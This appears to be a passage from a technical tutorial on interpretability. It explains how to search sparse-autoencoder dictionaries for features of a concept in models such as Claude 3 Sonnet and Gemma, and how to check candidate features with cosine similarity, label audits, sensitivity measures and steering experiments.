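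*Llama Scope* (2024) compares features with random vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, where $D$ is 4,096. Among 32,768 random vectors, the largest cosine between any two was 0.09. In a neighbourhood of 36 features related to threats to humanity, the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.28. That is a wide angle, 74 degrees, but two random vectors are very unlikely to be that close in so many dimensions.

Features whose cosine similarity is above chance can still differ in meaning. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) lists neighbours that its method picked while searching for features to make Gemma-2-2B less toxic. The descriptions below are shortened Neuronpedia labels.

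| Feature | Neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Differing values in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace | 0.54 |
| Differing values in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.44 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation that marks a pause or change of tone | 0.44 |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.24 |
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.20 |

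The pairs with the highest cosines seem unrelated, while the two pairs that are clearly related have the lowest. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the method considered only features that had already scored well on the task, so closer neighbours may exist. But the table is a good reason not to rely on a fixed cutoff. The random baseline assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but two real features can share a component for something their labels don't mention, such as grammar or tone.

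Related features can also be far apart. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features for words that begin with "a" followed by particular letters, such as "ac". The median cosine between these features was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 features and 0.008 in one of about 131,000, where a typical pair was practically perpendicular. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per token, so its size may not be the only reason for the drop. A search starting from one of these features in the larger dictionary would have found few of the others nearby.

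### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues describe the neighbourhoods of three features in detail, using all three of their dictionaries. They could combine the dictionaries because all three were trained on activations from the same layer, so their vectors lie in the same space.

The first neighbourhood surrounds the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its close neighbours are features for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, elsewhere in the region, are further away. Those further still represent tourist areas in other countries, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. The neighbours therefore share a city with the bridge at first, then a region, then a type of place. This connection fades gradually, so the searcher has to decide where to stop.

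The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has several distinct clusters. One concerns people with weakened immune systems. Features in one direction from it concern specific diseases, such as colds and flu, then immune responses and the organs involved. Features in another direction concern microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, then techniques such as vaccination. A separate cluster concerns legal and social immunity, which a set of medical prompts would probably have missed. This cluster doesn't help someone looking for medical features, but it may be the most interesting find for someone studying how Sonnet represents protection in general.

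The neighbourhood of an inner-conflict feature is less orderly, with different themes in different regions but no clean clusters. Features for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are farther away.

Templeton and colleagues report that features close to each other consistently had related meanings or contexts. They judged this by reading through the neighbourhoods of features that interested them, and they give no figure for how often a close neighbour is irrelevant.

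### One feature becoming eleven

The features around the Golden Gate Bridge feature also illustrate feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary appears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, the San Francisco feature splits into two and then eleven features in successively larger dictionaries, and these narrower features lie close to the original.

The L1 penalty encourages this, just as it favoured C in the toy dictionary. A small dictionary may have to represent a text about San Francisco hotels by combining its San Francisco feature with a hotel feature. A larger one has room for a feature for San Francisco hotels.

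Splitting affects where a search should start. If each of the eleven features has a cosine of 0.5 with the original, and the remaining parts of their vectors are perpendicular to one another, then the cosine between any two of the eleven is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A search from the original feature finds all eleven at 0.5, but a search from one of the eleven finds the other ten at only 0.25, where irrelevant features may outrank them. So it helps to find the concept in a small dictionary first, and then look for that feature's neighbours in a larger dictionary for the same layer. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easy because it has both a small and a large dictionary at every layer.

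This doesn't help if the small dictionary has no such feature. The 4M and 34M dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the team found no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the 1M dictionary. Even the 1M features closest to the earthquake group seemed unrelated to it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds both patterns in two dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. Many features in the larger dictionary have a very similar counterpart in the smaller one, but a long tail of features don't. For one of these, the closest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller dictionary reconstructed the activations much less accurately on text where the feature fired. This suggests that the feature carries information missing from the smaller dictionary, rather than dividing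 up information already there. The same comparison on text about earthquakes could show whether Sonnet's 1M dictionary lacks information about them or represents it with a combination of other features.

### Why a map can mislead

Templeton and colleagues also published an interactive map of their features, made with UMAP, a program designed to arrange points on a plane so that each stays near its closest neighbours. The map is convenient for browsing, but two dimensions are too few to show the distances correctly.

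In the San Francisco example above, each of the eleven features is 1.00 from the original feature and 1.22 from each of the others, since the straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$. On a plane, only four points can lie 1.00 from a centre while staying at least 1.22 from one another. A map of all eleven therefore has to place some of them too close together or too far from the original. An empty space between two clusters, such as the one between medical and legal immunity, may partly reflect the layout, and the searcher can check it by computing the cosines directly.

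### Similar directions and different firing

Because the encoder determines when a feature fires, two features with similar vectors need not fire on similar text.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure how similarly two features fire with

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the activations of the two features and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The result is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if they always fire in the same proportion. They prove that this number and the cosine can disagree completely, even in an SAE that rebuilds every activation perfectly. Two simple cases show how:

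| Case | Cosine | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two features have the same vector, but one fires only on French text and the other only on English text | 1 | 0 |
| Every input points along (0.6, 0.8), but the dictionary contains only A and B, which fire together to represent it | 0 | 1 |

The first case is an extreme form of splitting. In the second, the concept has no feature of its own, and a search from A would never reach B.

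Extreme cases like these are possible, but the two measures often agree in practice. In the GPT-2 comparison above, direction and firing were closely related for pairs with a cosine over 0.5, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 (1 would mean that one measure predicts the other exactly). A very close neighbour is therefore likely to fire on similar text. However, the comparison used two small dictionaries for a small model, and many neighbours in a typical list have cosines well below 0.5.

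Comparing encoder weights as well is a quick check. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matches Gemma Scope features to those of another set of SAEs, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Most features with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but for a smaller group the two methods gave different matches.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that a feature's vector can match a concept's direction almost perfectly even though the feature never fires when the concept is present. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model that represents 22 known concepts in eight dimensions, then matched each concept to the feature whose vector was closest to the concept's true direction. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features never fired when their concept was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one, including some whose cosine similarity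 to the true direction was almost exactly 1.

This is partly because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as researchers often do when testing whether an SAE has recovered a known direction. The toy model stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions. The feature for one concept in a pair has a cosine of −1 with the other concept's direction, so it counts as a perfect match for that concept even though it doesn't activate when only that concept is present. Keeping the sign when ranking neighbours avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help with the other cause. In the poorly trained SAE, which used a TopK design, other features activated more strongly and displaced the matched feature from the top K.

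Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 dictionary and found that a few feature vectors were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A feature that keeps appearing in the neighbour lists of unrelated concepts is therefore probably not specific to any of them.

### Similar directions and different effects

The toy dictionary also shows that similar vectors can have different effects. The cosine between B and C is 0.8, but B lowers the output $L = 4x_1 - 3x_2$ from the section on attribution, while C has no effect on it. This output depends on the small difference between the two directions.

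For a linear output, Suvorikova and colleagues derive a simple relation. They measure the similarity of two effects by removing each feature on the same inputs and comparing the changes in the output:

$$\text{similarity of effects} = \rho_{ij} \times \cos(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_i,\, \mathbf{J}\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how the rest of the model turns a change in the activations into a change in the output. It can map perpendicular vectors to similar output changes and similar vectors to different ones, so the cosine between two feature vectors doesn't determine how similar their effects are. If two features never fire together, their similarity is zero by this measure even if their vectors are identical. In steering, however, adding the same amount of either identical vector at the same point has the same effect, regardless of when the features fire. A neighbour with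 a nearly identical vector can therefore work well in place of the original feature for steering but poorly for detecting the concept.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested how well cosine similarity predicts a feature's effect on the model's behaviour. It ranked features by their similarity to the direction of a linear probe instead of to another feature. Removing the whole direction from the activations changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements. The table shows how much of this effect three sets of features reproduced.

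| Features removed | Statements on which behaviour changed |
|---|---|
| The 16 closest to the probe direction | 6.8% |
| 16 chosen for both closeness and a strong gradient | 12.1% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

Choosing features by cosine similarity worked much better than chance, but adding gradient information nearly doubled the effect. Someone who wants to change the model's output could therefore use cosine similarity to list neighbours and gradient-based attribution to choose among them.

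Cosine similarity is also an incomplete guide to links between layers. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) studied how features in one layer of the small model Pythia-160M affect features in the next. The study examined 262,735 combinations of an existing feature, a feature in the update that the next layer computes, and a feature in the result. The researchers removed the update feature and called the link strong if the resulting feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

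Overall, 14.5% of the combinations had a strong link. When the update feature and the resulting feature had a cosine of at least 0.7, the share rose to 70%, but these combinations made up only about 6% of all strong links. In 88% of strong links, the resulting feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both other features. High cosine was thus good evidence of a link, but a search based on it would have missed most strong links. In a less complete test on Gemma-3-4B, the share of strong links with both cosines below 0.7 was 54%.

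*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) offers some evidence for cosine similarity. It starts from one feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that affects how the model handles conflicting information, and finds the most similar feature in each other layer. Some features in adjacent layers were very similar and also had strong steering effects. Both similarity and effect tended to decrease with distance from layer 28. The result comes from a single starting feature, but it fits the point about steering, because features with nearly the same vector add nearly the same thing to the residual stream.

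The same feature can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) introduce Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. They remove one feature from the reconstruction in up to 64 contexts, record how the scores of all possible next tokens change, and test whether the changes point in a common direction across contexts.

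The method was applied to three Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. The effects of about 19% varied within a few directions, and the rest showed no clear pattern or very little structure. Features involved in copying or following rules from the prompt were even less consistent, which makes sense because a feature that helps copy a word has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

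If a feature's effect changes direction with the prompt, you can't tell from the cosine between its vector and another feature's how similar their effects will be on every prompt. However, Hoang and colleagues didn't compare neighbouring features, and their categories depend on the thresholds they chose.

### Concepts on a curved surface

Nearest-neighbour search works best when a concept's features lie in a compact group around one direction. Activations for some concepts form other shapes, such as a loop for the days of the week and a curved surface for colours in Llama-3.1-8B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls such a shape a concept manifold. Several features can cover a manifold, each responding to one region.

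Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each day, and their vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. Starting from Monday, the cosines are:

| Feature | Cosine with Monday |
|---|---|
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A search from Monday finds Tuesday and Sunday, but the other four days have negative cosines with Monday, so they rank below almost every unrelated feature, whose cosines are near zero. Repeating the search from each new day would still find the whole week. If the seven vectors also shared a component for "day of the week", their cosines would all be higher and the search would be easier.

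Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and looked at how the features represent years. Most of the SAEs had some features for years ending in a particular digit and others for particular decades. The year 1987 would activate a feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. These features work together, but there is no reason for their vectors to be similar.

The team compared five measures for grouping such features, using three features each for colours, days and temperatures. Neither cosine similarity nor the correlation between activation strengths separated the three groups. Two measures based on firing did best: how often one feature fires when another does, and the coupling between two features in an Ising model, which comes from physics. The coupling is positive if the two features fire together more often than expected from their individual rates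 and the other features, and negative if they do so less often. Strongly negative couplings are useful here because features for different days rarely fire on the same token but still belong to one concept.

Without any labelled examples, the Ising model found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements that the team hadn't known about. However, the comparison of measures used only nine features. Bhalla and colleagues consider the approach a workaround. Many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups unreliable.

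Searching for neighbours by direction and by firing can therefore miss different features. Suppose a San Francisco feature splits into eleven features that share its vector but each fire on a different eleventh of its activity. The formula of Suvorikova and colleagues gives a firing similarity $\rho$ of only 0.30 between the original and each new feature, and zero between any two new ones, although all the cosines are 1. A cosine search finds this group easily, but it could miss the features that represent years. A searcher with enough text to measure firing can make both lists and read the labels of the features on them.

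### Adding neighbours when steering

Splitting can also cause problems when someone selects features for steering by their scores on labelled examples. If a concept has split into several features, some may rank high and others low, although all would push the model in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues try to recover the low-ranked ones by adding neighbours. Their method selects $k$ features in four steps:

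1. Rank all features with an existing score, such as the difference of mean activation, and keep a pool of more than $k$ top-ranked features.
2. Take the best-ranked feature as a core feature and add its closest neighbours from the pool.
3. Continue down the ranking in the same way until the selection contains $k$ features.
4. Multiply each neighbour's steering strength by its cosine with the most similar core feature, so that distant neighbours count for less.

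The team tested this with four existing scores on three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and controlling how the model handles a conflict between its own knowledge and the prompt. Across Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose in all 24 combinations of score, task and model, by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity in Llama-2-7B with the difference of means. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 combinations. The fluency of the text hardly changed.

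These gains are small, and only 17 of the 24 passed a fairly lenient test of statistical significance ($p$ < 0.1). Better evidence for using neighbours comes from a comparison on Gemma-2-2B, where replacing them with random features from the same pool lowered the success rate by 2.0 to 6.1 points. Simply selecting ten times as many features also did worse than using neighbours, so the benefit doesn't come from the number of features alone. However, the original methods' success rates in this comparison differ by up to six points from those in the main results for the same model and task, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

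The neighbours also came only from features that had already ranked fairly high, so the experiment doesn't show that neighbours from the whole dictionary would help. A wider search would probably bring in more irrelevant features. When a core feature clearly fitted the task, such as the one for frustration and anger, its neighbours usually fitted as well. But Liu and colleagues found that the method often failed to find useful neighbours when the core feature was for something like medical test results.

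## Judging what a candidate feature responds to

A neighbour list or ranking always has a top entry, even if the dictionary contains no feature for the concept. The candidate's label is only a guess based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Before relying on the candidate, the searcher needs to know what else activates it, which cases of the concept it misses, and whether it affects the model's output.

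### Searching the labels

The quickest search uses only the features' labels. The searcher types "security vulnerability", and a tool such as Neuronpedia lists the features whose labels are closest in meaning. Such tools usually turn every label into a vector in advance, using a text-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For each query, the tool then computes one new vector and compares it with every label's vector. With 16,384 labels and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the comparisons take about 16 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second without running the language model under study.

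Searching by label ignores the feature's activations, so it depends on the label being right. Templeton and colleagues call a label a kind of "variable name", and like a variable name in a program, it can be wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was automatically labeled as firing on the preposition "on" but responds to nouns connected with television. A label search for "television" would miss this feature, and a search for prepositions would return it as a false candidate.

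### How often labels fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed by hand the labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20. The labels came from Delphi, a widely used labelling library from the research group EleutherAI. A good label had to meet five criteria, including covering most of the feature's activations, having clear limits and fitting into one or two short sentences. Nineteen labels, or 38%, failed at least one criterion.

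| Main problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, although the feature seems to be about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The 38% failure rate includes a label that was technically correct but used 89 words for a feature that fires on times and dates in event announcements, so it is not the share of false labels. The sample is also small. If these 50 features are typical of the dictionary, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

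Automatic scores don't reliably catch such failures. Delphi scores a label by having a language model use it to predict which texts (detection) or tokens (fuzzing) activate the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared these scores for three sets of labels on 27 features. Delphi wrote one set, an AI agent that could run its own experiments wrote another, and interpretability researchers wrote the third after testing prompts and steering the model.

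| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% |

The researchers' labels scored worst. One label described a feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". It scored 59% for detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that careful labels also cover the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, and that the added qualifications lead the scoring model to make mistakes. Some of the careful labels may simply have been worse. In either case, a high score is weak evidence that a label describes everything the feature does.

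The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that price, labelling one dictionary of 16,384 features would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000, for labels that score no better than Delphi's. It makes more sense to use the agent on the few candidates that a search returns.

An informal experiment tested features from the same layer of the same model on text written from their labels. ChatGPT divided each label's subject into five parts and wrote three phrases for each part. About 35% of the features fired across all five parts, about a third never fired, and the rest fired on only some parts. For example, a feature with a label about Danish history and politics responded mostly to war, especially the German occupation.

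This was partly because ChatGPT might describe curly braces instead of typing them when the feature fires on the braces themselves. But one feature labeled "statistical terms and variables related to research studies" didn't fire on regressions, correlations or p-values.

### Features with several meanings

A feature may also have more than one meaning, so *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each feature five labels instead of one. Its method, PRISM, takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. If the five labels are similar, the feature probably has one meaning.

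PRISM's clearest examples of units with several meanings are ordinary neurons. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, previously listed as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities, indefinite articles and other things. Of the four sets of units that Kopf and colleagues tested, the Gemma Scope features had the most consistent labels at every layer. All five labels for one of these features were about time. Unrelated meanings therefore seem to be a smaller problem for SAE features than for neurons, at least among strong activations, which are the only ones PRISM samples.

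The labels for the Gemma Scope features were consistent but not very accurate. Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts to match each label, then compared the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The best of the five labels had an average AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.85 for the GPT-2 XL neurons. This may understate how good the labels are, because the formula in the paper gives no credit for ties, and a sparse feature often has an activation of zero on both the matching text and the random one.

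### Specificity and weak activations

A label based on the strongest examples can be right about those examples and wrong about most of the others. When Claude 3 Opus graded activations for specificity, it used this scale from Templeton and colleagues:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text |
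| 2 | It is loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | It clearly fits the marked text |

A feature's score on the scale depends on where it fires as well as on the subject of the text. A feature that fires just after the evidence for its concept, as Sonnet's California feature does, might get a 2 even though it works correctly.

The team graded four features with straightforward descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. All four got high grades for their strong activations and lower grades for their weaker ones. The transit feature, for example, fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. It fires weakly on some text about other things, such as mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

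Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the decline. The strength of an activation might reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central the example is to the concept. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere with each other, as A and B did with C in the toy dictionary. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations. Rewriting the description would fix only this last problem, so the searcher should read some weak examples before deciding what the feature represents.

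*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only very strong activations, which the critic estimates from Anthropic's graph to be under 10% of the total. The same concern applies to the feature for errors in code. Shutting down an AI system whenever this feature fired would cause too many false alarms, and raising the threshold would miss some real errors.

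In reply, a commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones does. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens. On 80 of them the text is about the bridge and the activation is 30, and on the other 920 the text is about something else and the activation is 1. Only 8% of the activations are about the bridge, but they make up 72% of the total strength (2,400 of 3,320).

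Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This argument helps someone who wants to know what a feature mainly contributes to the output, but not someone building a monitor, who has to deal with every false alarm. As a partial solution for people reading lists of active features, the critic suggests hiding any feature below about half its maximum activation. The commenter also concedes that weak activations have some effect, so the model may be using them for something the label doesn't mention.

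### Measuring sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues made only one basic check of sensitivity. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a broader test, finding every occurrence of "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plotting the feature's activation on each one. That would work for names, but abstract concepts have no fixed phrase to search for.

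Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a method that needs neither a phrase nor a label:

1. Run two million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample that favours strong activations.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten new passages of the same kind.
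3. Run the new passages through the model and count how many activate the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

They left out labels because early trials with labels in the prompt produced texts that were less likely to activate the feature. Labels were sometimes too general, which may also help explain why a third of the features did not activate in the ChatGPT experiment, which relied on labels alone.

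The team sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. They dropped those that fired too rarely to provide 15 passages, and those that often stopped firing once the passages were shortened. This left 2,061 features, most of which had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. So only a small minority of the interpretable features had poor sensitivity, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this paper as showing that most do.

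A low score could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad examples. To test this, people compared texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that were real examples. So the features were missing cases that looked just like the ones they activate on. One known cause is absorption, where a narrower feature activates in place of a general one on some of the general feature's cases.

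Average feature sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend among smaller dictionaries in all seven SAE designs they tested. At a given size, dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% has a 15% chance of scoring 50% or less. The filter removed 79% of the features sampled from the dictionary, so the averages describe common features that don't need much context.

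The method also measures sensitivity to the feature's own pattern, which may be narrower than the searcher's concept. A feature that fires on every buffer overflow and nothing else would score 1.0, but it would miss every other kind of vulnerability if used to detect insecure code. A searcher can adapt the method by generating texts from a description of the concept instead and making sure they cover its different forms.

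### Testing a feature by hand

Templeton and colleagues' work on feature 1013764 in the 1M dictionary is a good model for checking a candidate feature. The feature fired almost continuously from the point where a short Python function used a variable called `rihgt` instead of `right`. Many descriptions fit that behavior, so in each further test they changed something that would distinguish one description from another.

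| Input | Fires? | Description ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar misspellings in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | Yes | Errors in Python only |
| English directions with "turn rihgt" | No | Typos in general, or the string "rihgt" |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Yes | Misspelt names in code only |
| A Python function that repeats a message, called with −1 repetitions | Yes | Expressions with no valid result |

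The English test is especially useful because it keeps the misspelling and changes only the context. A typo in a different word would not have ruled out that the feature responds to "rihgt" itself.

The last test also suggests that the feature does more than predict an upcoming error message. That prediction could explain why the feature responds to the misspellings and the division by zero, which appear in what look like terminal sessions, where an error message would probably come next. But Python accepts −1 repetitions without an error and prints nothing, so a feature that only predicted error messages should have been inactive there, unless Sonnet wrongly predicted one.

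Templeton and colleagues then read passages from the training data on which the feature fires. The passages included array overflows, adding text to a number, claims such as `1==2` and programs that exit with an error code. The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code.

A feature that responds to anything surprising in code would also pass all of these tests. A function that consistently uses the name `rihgt` would help distinguish the two, because the spelling is odd but the code works. If the feature fired there, "code error" would be the wrong name for it.

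Another feature in the same dictionary fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not on the same name when the function multiplies them. It also fires when the function only calls another function that adds. Because the name is the same in each case, these closely matched examples show that the feature depends on what the function does.

### Steering as a causal test

All of these tests show when a feature fires, but not whether the model uses it. Steering tests its effect. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ at a token and the searcher wants it to be $c$, they replace the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

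$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the feature vector. The model then runs on as usual. If the feature's maximum is 10 and it is silent on a token, steering it to three times its maximum adds $30\,\mathbf{v}_i$ there.

Templeton and colleagues steered the code-error feature in three ways:

| Code in the prompt | Feature set to | Sonnet's continuation |
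|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | An invented error message |
| With the misspelling | −5 times its maximum | The result that correct code would give |
| With the misspelling, then a sign that a new line of code follows | −5 times its maximum | The function again, without the misspelling |

In the last case, Sonnet fixed the bug without being asked. That fits a feature that responds to errors better than one that responds to error messages, since the fix comes before any message would appear. The team notes that this result depends on the details of the prompt.

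Steering is most convincing when the label predicts a specific result. For example, the team set the addition feature to five times its maximum while Sonnet predicted the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Disrupting the model at random would be unlikely to produce that answer.

Successful steering doesn't show that the feature works this way in normal use. ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the SAE would never give a value of −5 times the maximum on real text. Sonnet produced racist abuse when a feature for hatred and slurs was set to 20 times its maximum, but the team notes that this doesn't mean it would do so when running normally.

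Guo and colleagues measured how unusual the changes from steering are. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and compared the change with the differences between activations within a group. In a typical group, almost all of the change was in directions that these differences didn't cover. Each group had at most eleven prompts, though, so a larger sample would cover more directions. Ablating the feature on text where it naturally fires is a useful second test, because it removes only what was already there.

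### Features that detect and features that produce

A candidate can pass every test of when it fires and still fail to steer the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* shows this with two scores. Both use the 20 tokens whose logits the feature vector would raise most if it went straight to the model's output, a shortcut called the logit lens.

The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increase the feature. They take whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest and compute

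$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

For example, a feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strength has no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if it had just read "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength makes the model write naturally about hair, but at a higher strength the model repeats "hair".

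A feature that detects a concept can strongly affect the model's output, but it may produce what usually follows the concept rather than the concept itself. The code-error feature seems to behave partly this way, since it makes Sonnet write an error message after correct code. The insecure-code feature instead makes Sonnet write a vulnerability.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. The best layer to search therefore depends on whether the goal is to detect a concept or to make the model produce it.

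*SAEs Are Good for Steering* then returns to AxBench, the benchmark on which SAE features had steered poorly, and drops features with low output scores. The table shows steering scores out of 2 for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features in the new experiment, no filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
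| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appears before any filtering. The filter raises the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Like Jørgensen and Hansen's selection, it also drops the concepts whose features fail. A searcher with several candidates can still use the output score as a quick check, since it takes one run of the model per feature.

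Labels based on activating text tend to miss features whose main role is in the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that these make up about 15% of the features they examined. One such feature anticipates that the next word will relate to applications. A researcher's label for this role got a detection score of 55%, while Delphi's description of the input got 85.5%. Reading the tokens a feature promotes, as well as those it fires on, helps identify these features.

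Features are harder to judge in the middle layers, such as the one Sonnet's dictionaries cover, where the input and output scores from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* both tend to be low. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in these layers, neither the activating text nor the logit lens alone reliably describes what a feature does to the output. Its method, DAFI, changes the feature in contexts where it already fires and records how the model's predictions shift. On 100 features from five layers, DAFI described the features' effects on the output better than Token Change, an existing method, at every layer.

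## Why no search is exhaustive

A candidate that fires on the right text and steers the model as expected is a good feature for the concept, but the dictionary may contain others. Someone who calls a search exhaustive could mean any of three things:

- They examined every feature in the dictionary.
- They found every feature in the dictionary that is tied to the concept.
- They found everything that the model represents about the concept.

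Examining every feature mostly requires enough resources. Finding every relevant feature is harder, because a feature can represent part of a concept that its label doesn't mention. Finding everything the model represents would also require a complete dictionary. Templeton and colleagues don't claim to have done any of these for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they don't believe they have found anywhere near all the features in the one layer they studied.

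### What each method leaves out

All the search methods save time by looking at only part of the dictionary, and a relevant feature can lie outside that part.

| Method | What it can return | A feature it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top features on one prompt | The strongest few at one token | Sonnet's Lakers feature, 70th on the Kobe Bryant prompt |
| Attribution | Features that affect one chosen output | Sonnet's California feature, when the question is about the team's rival |
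| Positive and negative prompts | Features active on every positive and no negative | Sonnet's feature for dialogue and assistants, probably removed by the weather question |
| Ranking on labelled examples | Features that separate the examples on average | A feature for one rare kind of vulnerability, like the invented feature Z |
| Nearest neighbours | Features whose vectors lie close to a known one | A feature for years ending in 7, when the search starts from one for the 1980s |
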